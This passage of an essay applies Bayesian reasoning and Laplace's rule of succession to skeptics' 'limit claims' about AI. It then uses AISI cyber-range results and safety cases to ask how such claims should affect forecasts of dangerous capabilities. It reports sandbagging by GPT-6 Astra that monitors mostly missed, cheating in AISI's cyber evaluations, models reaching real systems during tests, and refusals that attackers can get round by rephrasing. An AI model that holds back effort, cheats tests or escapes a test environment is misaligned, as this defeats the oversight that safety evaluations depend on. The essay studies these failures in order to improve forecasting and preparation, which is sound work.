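Suppose that networks go on to pass two more exams, each resting on a separate assumption that the skeptic again rates at 0.6. If the core is true, a network can pass only if the assumption is false, so the probability of a pass is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If the core is false, the probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. Each pass therefore multiplies the odds on the core by 0.20 / 0.62, or about 0.32. Over the three passes, the odds fall from 9 to 2.9, 0.94 and 0.30, and the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.74, 0.48 and 0.23. It was reasonable for the skeptic to blame the first exam, but the skeptic now has to believe that all three exams were bad, which is much less plausible.

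The result is quite different if one assumption underlies all three exams. The probability of three passes is then 0.4 × 0.5³ = 0.05 if the core is true, and 0.6 × 0.5³ + 0.4 × 0.8³ = 0.28 if it is false. The core's probability falls to 0.74 after the first pass, 0.69 after the second and 0.62 after the third. After the first pass the skeptic already thinks that the assumption is probably false, and if it is, all three exams are bad for the same reason. The later passes lower the core's probability further only because networks are more likely to pass a bad exam if the core is also false. If their chance of passing a bad exam when the core is false were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the core's probability would fall to 0.78 after the first pass and stay there after any further passes.

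For a skeptic with these starting beliefs, the same three results could leave the probability of the core at 0.62 if the exams have a common flaw, or 0.23 if their flaws are separate. Three sets of questions that have been on the web for years all rely on the assumption that the network hasn't seen the answers. Freshly written prompts about everyday situations, new olympiad problems and a theorem that nobody had proved do not share that weakness, though a critic might find another that they do share. A skeptic who thought a common flaw and three separate ones equally likely before seeing the results should end up at about 0.50.

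The calculation also has to include predicted failures. With the same numbers, a network has a 0.80 chance of failing an exam if the core is true and 0.38 if it is false, so each failure multiplies the odds on the core by about 2.1. Three failures roughly cancel two passes. This holds only if people who reject the core would have expected a pass more often than not. When a benchmark is new and very hard, hardly anyone expects current models to do well, so a failure is almost as likely if the core is false as if it is true, and it barely changes the odds. In this calculation, Lakatos's demand for novelty amounts to requiring predictions that have different probabilities on the two views.

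How a prediction fails also matters, because a false prediction can still raise the probability of the theory behind it. Dorling describes an experiment by Einstein and de Haas, who tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The measured effect differed from the prediction by a factor of two, but physicists still took it as strong support because no rival theory gave any reason to expect an effect even roughly like it. Aidan McLau forecast that an OpenAI model would probably solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. He was wrong by about nine months, but the solution in September 2026 supports his general view of how fast AI was improving. Skeptics can use the same argument about GPT-3, which refuted Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic but became less accurate with each extra digit.

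### Where the numbers come from

Peter Urbach, whose appraisal of the IQ dispute fared badly, later became a leading advocate of this approach. With Colin Howson, he wrote that Bayes's theorem answers the questions Lakatos left open. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, argues that the theorem does not really answer them. Hartmann (2024) recalls that she called the exercise "Dorling's Homework Problem". The nickname fits because anyone who already knows which hypothesis scientists blamed can look for starting probabilities that make blaming it rational. Hartmann thinks highly of Bayesian methods but doubts that this use of them would have impressed Lakatos.

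The objection is strong when someone chooses the numbers after seeing the results. A skeptic could look at three passes, say that the exams had never seemed very good, and keep most of their confidence in the core. Writing the numbers next to the claim in the register before the exam prevents this. Better still, people can investigate the test assumption separately, for example by checking whether scores fall on fresh questions, so that they have some evidence for the 0.6.

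The table below shows how much the results depend on confidence in the exams. The core starts at 0.9 in every row, and the chances of a pass are the same as before.

| Confidence in each test assumption | Core after one pass | After three, separate assumptions | After three, one shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

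The starting probability of the core matters too. With the assumptions separate and rated at 0.6, three passes lower one skeptic's probability from 0.99 to 0.77 and another's from 0.5 to 0.03. It would be a mistake to quote any of these figures as the probability that Marcus or anyone else is right. But the core becomes less probable in every case, and the calculation shows where two people disagree. If one ends at 0.77 and the other at 0.03, they may agree completely about the exams and differ only in their starting probabilities.

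### Laplace's rule of succession

A much simpler argument ignores cores and assumptions. Limit claims have usually failed, so the next one will probably fail too. Laplace, whose mistake about the moon gave Dorling his example, also supplied the standard formula for this kind of inference. If *s* of *n* past claims held, the probability that the next one holds is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that limit claims hold at some unknown rate *p*, that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start, and that, given *p*, the claims are independent. If *n* claims have all failed, the plausibility of each value of *p* is proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging *p* with these weights gives

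∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. In effect, the rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that a short run of failures never makes success look impossible.

If none of ten limit claims held, the next has a 1 in 12 chance of holding, or about 8 percent. That figure assumes the claims are independent. Marcus's doubts about tracking simple situations and Pinker's about larger GPTs failed largely because of the same improvements in the same models, so they are hardly two separate trials. If the ten claims carry only as much information as three independent ones, the chance rises to 1 in 5. By the usual formula from survey statistics, *n* equally correlated results are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between any two of them. A correlation of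 only about 0.26 is enough to reduce ten results to three.

A low probability that the next claim holds also doesn't mean that all the current claims will fail. After *n* failures in a row, the rule implies that the next *k* claims will all fail with probability (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *k* + 1). If critics put forward five new claims after ten independent failures, the chance that at least one holds is 5 in 16, or 31 percent. After three such failures, it is 5 in 9, or 56 percent.

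The rule is meant for someone who knows nothing else about the subject. Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that anyone who understood what causes day and night should be far more confident. Similarly, someone who has read the proof that a single-layer perceptron can't compute exclusive-or doesn't need the failure rate of limit claims to judge that claim.

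### What goes into the count

People repeat failed limit claims because they are funny, but they have little reason to bring up sound ones again. Suppose critics have made 40 claims, of which 30 held and 10 failed, and people remember nine of the failures but only three of the successes. The rule of succession gives the next claim a 31/42, or 74 percent, probability of holding on the full record, and 4/14, or 29 percent, on the remembered one. davegoldblatt had AI models score 2,218 of Marcus's claims from 474 posts, and few of the accurate ones are famous. *2025 in AI predictions* grades as correct his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025. Even one extra success makes a difference when the record is short. If Chollet's claim about scaling text prediction counts as having held, the record is one in eleven instead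 of none in ten, and the next claim's probability rises from 8 percent to 15 percent.

Predictions that little will change, like many of Marcus's for 2025, distort the count in the other direction. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, graded 59 of the predictions in its 2018 to 2024 editions and found 31 hits, 8 partly right and 20 misses, a strict hit rate of 53 percent. It warns that anyone could score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. Many of its predictions are of unlikely events, so being right about half the time is respectable.

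We must also choose which claims to count, known as choosing a reference class. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018, many of the form "no earlier than" a given year. In mid-2026, he reviewed the remaining predictions in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so Brooks declared himself right eighteen months early. He also declared himself right that, before 2028, no robots would help old people wash and get out of bed, or carry a parcel through the front door. Brooks, who founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, says he has seen no convincing demonstration of either.

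Suppose nine of ten such claims about robots and cars held, but none of ten about language and mathematics did. The rule then gives the next limit claim a probability of 83 percent if it is grouped with robots and cars, 8 percent if it is grouped with language and mathematics, and 45 percent if all twenty claims count as one class. Someone who chooses the class after seeing the outcomes can get any of these answers. Choosing a particular skeptic has the same effect. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, notes that Meta, which Zitron had called dying, grew its revenue by another 30 percent in the first half of 2026. Skeptics would look very unreliable if the record were built on Zitron's claims, but reliable if it were built on Brooks's.

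The best reference class is probably the past claims that resemble the new one in whatever made them succeed or fail. For a claim about theorem proving, those are claims about tasks with plentiful text and quick, reliable checking. For a claim about household robots, they are claims about work in cluttered rooms, where data is scarce and mistakes break things. Many of Brooks's claims are also about when a product will be on sale, and almost anything can delay a product. He correctly predicted that weekly tourist flights to the edge of space would not begin before 2022, but an analyst who knew nothing about rockets could have got that right. The weekly flights still haven't begun, partly because the company Blue Origin paused its flights for two years to concentrate on the moon.

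Brooks's scoring also needs some care. For the prediction about 50 cities, he agreed to count taxis that remote staff can help, which made it easier to prove him wrong. But he also predicted that no driverless taxi would take passengers between places of their choosing in a major American city before 2032, and Waymo's customers can already do something very like this. Brooks still lists that prediction as open, apparently because people can intervene remotely. A stricter judge would mark it as a failure, although Brooks has kept a better public record than almost anyone. In 2018 he also expected the popular press to be reporting by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over, but its greatest successes came later.

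Claims that something will *never* happen bias the count in another way, because nobody can confirm them. Suppose critics have made ten such claims, of which six are true and engineers have refuted the other four. The settled claims are then four failures and no successes, so the rule gives the next claim a 1 in 6 chance of being true, even though six of the ten are true. A deadline solves this problem. Brooks uses "not in my lifetime" to mean not before 2050, so people will be able to confirm those claims as well as refute them.

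Philosophers of science have long debated a similar inference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* calls the pessimistic induction. Scientists have abandoned many successful theories in the past, so we should expect them to abandon today's theories too. One weakness of this inference is that a few unstable subjects can supply most of the failures. Suppose ten critics each have one current limit claim. Nine of the claims have stood for years under serious testing, but the tenth critic has had to replace his ten times. The register shows ten failures and ten claims still standing, which makes the whole group look bad even though only one of the current claims has failed predecessors.

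Finally, the induction relies on a trend continuing, and trends end. The same rule can estimate the chance of that. METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete go back to 2019, so the trend has lasted about seven years. If each year counts as a trial, the chance that the trend breaks is 1 in 9 for the next year and 5 in 13, or 38 percent, within five years. These estimates are crude, because years of growth are not independent trials and people know a lot about what drives them. But anyone who uses Laplace's rule to dismiss the next limit claim should accept that it also gives the trend a substantial chance of ending.

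### Doubting the mechanism and doubting a slowdown

Most limit claims contain a prediction and a reason for it. Marcus predicts that networks will remain unreliable *because* they lack built-in symbolic operations. The three-pass calculation lowers the probability of the reason. The prediction can still come true for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips, money or suitable data. If *M* is the claimed mechanism and *N* the outcome that AI still lacks some ability at a given date, then

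P(*N*) = P(*M*) × P(*N* if *M* is true) + P(not *M*) × P(*N* if *M* is false)

For example, the ability could be keeping a small company's accounts for a year without supervision, with a deadline at the end of 2028. If *N* has a probability of 0.95 when the mechanism is real and 0.30 when it isn't, a skeptic who gives the mechanism 0.9 should give *N* about 0.89. After three passes on separate assumptions, the mechanism's probability falls to 0.23, but *N* is still at about 0.45. Roughly half of that 0.45 comes from cases in which the mechanism isn't real but progress is too slow anyway.

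People on both sides confuse these two doubts. An enthusiast who has watched Marcus's theory lose support may conclude that nothing will hold AI back, but that conclusion would require a separate argument about chips, money and data. A skeptic may treat any pause as proof of the theory. Yet a pause caused by a chip shortage would be about equally likely whether or not networks need built-in symbols, so it should leave the odds on the theory almost unchanged. If OpenAI's pretraining slowed only because the company had not scaled up its runs, as gw argues, that pause is equally weak evidence about whether networks can reason.

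## Weighing limit claims in forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Governments and AI companies try to forecast when AI will be able to do serious harm so they can prepare. People who accept a limit claim will expect dangerous abilities later, or never, and will see less reason to prepare. Most forecasters in recent years have underestimated AI, but many of them didn't believe in any particular limit.

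### How forecasters have erred

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, held in the summer and autumn of 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. On the 38 short-term questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But both underestimated AI progress, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters did so more. They gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, while the specialists gave it 8.6 percent.

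This surprise favours the specialists' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a factor of 3.7, since the specialists gave the event an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. One such surprise doesn't make someone a bad forecaster, because about one in 43 events that deserve a 2.3 percent chance will happen. Language models also beat expectations on three benchmarks covering mathematics, academic knowledge and the reading of long passages, but the four misses are related, so they count for less than four independent ones.

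The institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put this risk at 0.3 percent a year, but at 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do that before 2030. But the institute and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched such a team on the test.

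An expert who stood by both answers should therefore have raised the estimated risk fivefold immediately. The experts were wrong about when the ability would arrive, but they had already identified ways to reduce the risk. The median expert thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring it back down to 0.4 percent.

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached 100 billion by July. Todd expected faster progress than most, yet he predicted that models would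 score only 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of the year, about a third of what they had reached by September.

The forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were even further off. On Metaculus, a site that pools people's predictions, the expected date of a solution was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and around 2035 just before the announcement in November. Mowshowitz points out that many users don't keep their predictions up to date, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it gave 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". Yet if a solution has an even chance of arriving by 2035, and is equally likely to come at any time, the chance for any 40 days is about 0.9 percent.

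Within about a week, the odds on a real-money market that someone would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thinks 5 percent was too low but the jump was an overreaction.

### Whether limit claims caused the errors

Limit claims probably misled people in late 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalls that much of the industry believed AI agents could not do significant jobs until they became a hundred times more reliable, learned continually from experience, or had a very different design. The programmer Andrej Karpathy expected useful agents to take another decade, but two months later he was calling them a "powerful alien tool". As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress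 on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. Developers had trained the models further, and each step in a long task had become less likely to go wrong.

But forecasters have made similar errors without assuming a limit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, estimates AI's time horizon on computer-security tasks, much as METR does for software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models then beat both trends. AISI had based its estimates on a curve fitted to past results, and progress sped up.

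Ajeya Cotra, who takes very fast progress seriously, made the same kind of error. In January 2026, Cotra expected models to reach a time horizon of about 24 hours on software tasks by December, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By early March, more than 100 hours seemed likely to Cotra (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Cotra's ten other January predictions did better. They gave five tasks an 80 percent chance and five harder ones a 20 percent chance, which implies about five successes by the end of the year. Cotra's August review suggests about four, counting two debatable ones (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Mathematics was well ahead of schedule, but no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

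A limit claim alone also doesn't easily explain the olympiad forecast. Suppose superforecasters thought AI had no chance of gold if some limit was real and an even chance otherwise. To reach 2.3 percent, they would have needed to be about 95 percent sure of the limit. It seems more likely that they gave gold a low chance either way. Williams describes a more general reason for doubt, which is that "crazy things rarely happen". Someone who applies that rule to AI will underestimate progress when it is fast, whatever they think about neural networks.

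So limit claims seem to have contributed to some of the errors and only coincided with others. A forecaster who stops believing in limits will still predict capabilities too late if they assume too slow a trend, and may predict them too early after a week of startling news.

### Cyber attack from April to December 2026

Breaking into computer networks is the dangerous capability with the best public record of tests. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has AI agents try to take them over.

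| Published in 2026 | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones: 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts; Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average |
| April | Cooling Tower: includes industrial equipment | Mythos Preview failed |
| May | Both | A newer version of Mythos Preview solved the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 |
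| December | Zero Energy: hardened, with no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time; GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 |

The first two networks were easy targets because they had weaknesses for the models to find, nobody was defending them, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore wrote in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. This described the evidence fairly, but a reader who took it to mean that AI could break into only weakly defended networks would have had to revise that view by December.

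AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber range with help from a security company, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive as saying the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models had no human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models found routes into the network that its designers had not intended. They did so by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

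The conditions still favoured the attacker in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyber attacks.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding.
- One of Windows' standard protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onward.
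- The goal was narrow: to get administrator control of the research part of the network.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- A mistake in the setup of a router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside.

Because of the router mistake, the test provides little evidence about getting into a company from the internet. It is better evidence about what happens once an attacker is inside, and real attackers often get in with a stolen password. The lack of defenders is the larger gap, because a security team would have plenty of time to notice something during a 15-hour run.

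Other conditions worked against the models, which had no internet access and no human steering them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a separate evaluation on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Their failure on the Elite challenges leaves some room for a limit claim, though GPT-6.2 Astra came later.

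### Four questions to ask of a limit claim

Before lowering a forecast because of a limit claim, a forecaster should ask:

1. Which mechanism does the claim name?
2. Does that mechanism affect the harmful task?
3. Can tools or human help get round it?
4. What early sign would refute it?

A claim that fails the first question is of little use in a forecast. If a critic says only that models don't really understand computer networks, nobody can work out from that whether models will be able to break into one.

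Claims about reliability often fail at the second question. Marcus expects networks without symbolic machinery to remain unreliable, and he may be right. That matters a great deal to a company that wants an agent to do its accounts, but an attacker can try again. Someone who succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10 will succeed at least once in five independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. Defenders change this. Suppose the attacker keeps trying, but half of the failures alert a security team that then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding is

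0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46

If the team catches 90 percent of failures, the chance falls to 0.32. Unreliability therefore protects a company mainly when someone is watching.

The third question rules out many claims about what neural networks can do by themselves. Attackers don't care whether their system is a hybrid, and will give the network a code interpreter, a library of hacking tools and expert advice if that helps. AISI did not measure how much its models would help a skilled human attacker, so its autonomous runs don't settle what a model and such an attacker could do together.

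| Limit claim | Does it affect the harmful task? | Can tools or people get round it? | Early sign against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks can't reason reliably without built-in symbols | Only weakly for cyber attack, since attackers can retry | Yes, with ordinary software | Original security research by an agent; already seen |
| AI improves slowly where nobody can quickly check the result | Little for breaking into a network; more for biological work, where experiments take weeks | Partly, with expert judgment | Success on long projects without clear feedback |
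| A live security team will stop AI attackers | Yes, directly | Unknown | Repeated success in a range with active defenders |
| Text can't teach practical laboratory skills | Yes, for biological weapons | Yes, if a trained person does the work | Novices doing much better in a real laboratory with AI help |

The claim about quick checking has held up better than most skeptical claims, but it offers little reassurance about cyber attacks. A program can check immediately whether an attack has gained control of a machine, so developers can train models on this skill much as they do on mathematics. The claim about security teams comes from defenders' experience, doesn't depend on any theory of neural networks, and is easy to test. AISI plans to add active defences to its cyber ranges and to separate breaking in from moving around once inside.

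### From a weight to a decision

Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2027, AI will be able to take over a hardened network while a security team is defending it. If a limit claim that passes the four questions is true, the chance might be 0.02, to allow for some way round the limit that nobody has thought of. If the limit isn't real and the trend continues, the chance might be 0.6. That figure should already allow for ordinary causes of delay, such as a shortage of chips. With a weight *w* on the limit, the forecast is

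P = *w* × 0.02 + (1 − *w*) × 0.6

The skeptic whose confidence fell to 0.23 after three exams with separate flaws should forecast a 0.47 probability for the hacking capability, while the skeptic who ended at 0.62, because the three exams shared one flaw, should forecast 0.24. Both forecasts are illustrative, but they show how a disagreement about old exams affects a forecast about hacking.

Whether that difference matters depends on the cost of preparing. If preparation would prevent the loss entirely, it is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is greater than the cost of preparing divided by the size of the loss. We assume for now that the loss is certain to follow once AI has the ability.

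| Cost of preparing, as a share of the loss | Skeptic with weight 0.62 (forecast 0.24) | Skeptic with weight 0.23 (forecast 0.47) | Weight on the limit above which preparing is not worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Prepare | Prepare | 0.95 |
| 0.15 | Prepare | Prepare | 0.78 |
| 0.30 | Don't | Prepare | 0.52 |
| 0.40 | Don't | Prepare | 0.34 |
| 0.55 | Don't | Don't | 0.09 |

If preparing costs 5 percent of the loss, both skeptics should prepare, even if they still disagree about neural networks. To justify refusing, someone would have to be about 95 percent sure of the limit. The weight given to the limit claim changes the decision only when preparing costs between 24 and 47 percent of the loss. Rebuilding all of a hospital's computer systems might cost that much, but installing updates promptly does not.

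But the assumption that ability always leads to loss is too strong. An attacker also has to choose this target, have access to such a model, and do real damage. If the chance of all that is *h*, the forecasts become 0.47*h* and 0.24*h*. If preparing costs a twentieth of the potential loss, both skeptics should still prepare when *h* is above about 0.21, and neither should when it is below about 0.11. Between those values, only the skeptic with the higher forecast should prepare, so their disagreement about the limit matters. Forecasters who work only on *w* may be neglecting the more important number, *h*.

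Some preparation is worthwhile whether or not the claims about deep learning's limits are correct. After the April tests, AISI recommended regular security updates, strict access controls and thorough logging, all of which also protect against human attackers. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) addresses its warning to all organisations. For most of them, the extra burden of preparing for AI attackers is having to take overdue security measures sooner.

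### Inability arguments and why they expire

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The simplest kind relies on an *inability argument*, that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing in this way that a model has no offensive cyber capabilities. An argument of this type needs roughly four steps:

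1. To cause the harm, the system would have to be able to do certain tasks.
2. A set of tests fairly represents those tasks, or easier versions of them.
3. The testers did their best to get the system to succeed.
4. The system failed, so it can't cause the harm.

The conclusion covers only the system the testers examined, with the tools and computing power it had at the time. Without a limit claim, the argument stops applying as models improve. A company might find a limit claim attractive because it would extend the conclusion to future systems.

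A limit claim can become outdated without a new model release. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in April, but a newer version of the same model solved it in three of ten attempts in May. Even if a model fails ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, since a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts about one time in twenty.

The third step is often the weakest. In its time-horizon tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare them over time, and it acknowledges that this understates their ability. On the ranges, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and found performance still rising. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, but AISI says that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have changed that. A model may also fail because it is holding back effort. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back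 on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes underperformance that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed. Passing scores can mislead too, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

A safety margin shrinks as models improve. Suppose a harmful task would take an expert 16 hours and a model can manage only 4-hour tasks. Its successors would close that gap by doubling the task length twice, which would take 16 months at the rate AISI estimated in November 2025 and a little over nine months at the rate it estimated in February 2026. Newer models beat both trends, so a company that had set its review date by the first estimate would probably have checked too late. It is safer to list the events that would void the safety argument, such as a new version of the model, a larger computing budget, better tools or a competitor's success on the same test.

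OpenAI's inability argument for cyber attack lapsed before the company released GPT-6 Astra. Its highest danger level, "Critical", covers models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In a statement about the then-unreleased model, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" this level. That was enough to end the argument, without OpenAI having to show that the model was dangerous.

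A company in that position has to argue from safeguards instead. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can rephrase a request many times. Safeguards also don't protect against models that anyone can download and modify. AISI found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed ones released four to seven months earlier, but cautions that this doesn't show whether open models will catch up with the latest jumps in closed models' abilities. If they do, their current lack of those abilities will protect the public for only a matter of months.

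Developers can also try to limit what a model can do. In October 2026, AISI reported on open protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The method worked, but others could undo it with further training.

### The case for skepticism about harm

A skeptic can accept all these test results and still doubt that serious harm is near. For much of 2026, the evidence from real attacks supported that doubt. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates for months, with no comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still had not seen such a rise. AI had been helping defenders find their own weaknesses before attackers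 did.

Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported an NCSC warning that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. But the attackers were using known weaknesses, and the NCSC said their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. None of them resembled the original research that the Astra models did in Zero Energy. There is a delay between tests and harm, but in this case it seems to be months. Tests can also cause trouble themselves. Over the summer, models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords.

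Physical steps slow things down more. A model that answers virologists' questions well can't grow a virus, and the person it advises still needs materials, equipment and practice. Each experiment takes days or weeks, and a failed one may not reveal what went wrong. Even assuming that AI matched the virologists, the median expert put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 1.5 percent. That is alarming for an event that could kill more than 100,000 people, but the experts still expected most years to pass without one.

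The skeptics' other good argument is that warnings about dangerous capabilities can be false alarms. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Someone who follows the rule for low-effort preparation and acts on every 24 percent risk will prepare for something that doesn't happen about three times in four. That can be sensible, as with smoke detectors, but people who hear several warnings and see no disaster may ignore the next one.

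The calculation can include this cost. Let *c* be the cost of preparing and *f* the damage that a false alarm does to trust, both as shares of the loss. Preparing is then worthwhile if

P > (*c* + *f*) / (1 + *f*)

If *c* is 0.05 and *f* is 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.14, and both skeptics should still prepare. If *f* is 0.3, the threshold is 0.27, so the skeptic who forecasts 0.24 should wait and the one who forecasts 0.47 should still prepare. A public warning that closes hospitals for a week might damage trust that much, while quietly installing security updates would do almost no damage. A forecaster who gives a limit claim a lot of weight therefore has better grounds for opposing the warning than for opposing the updates.
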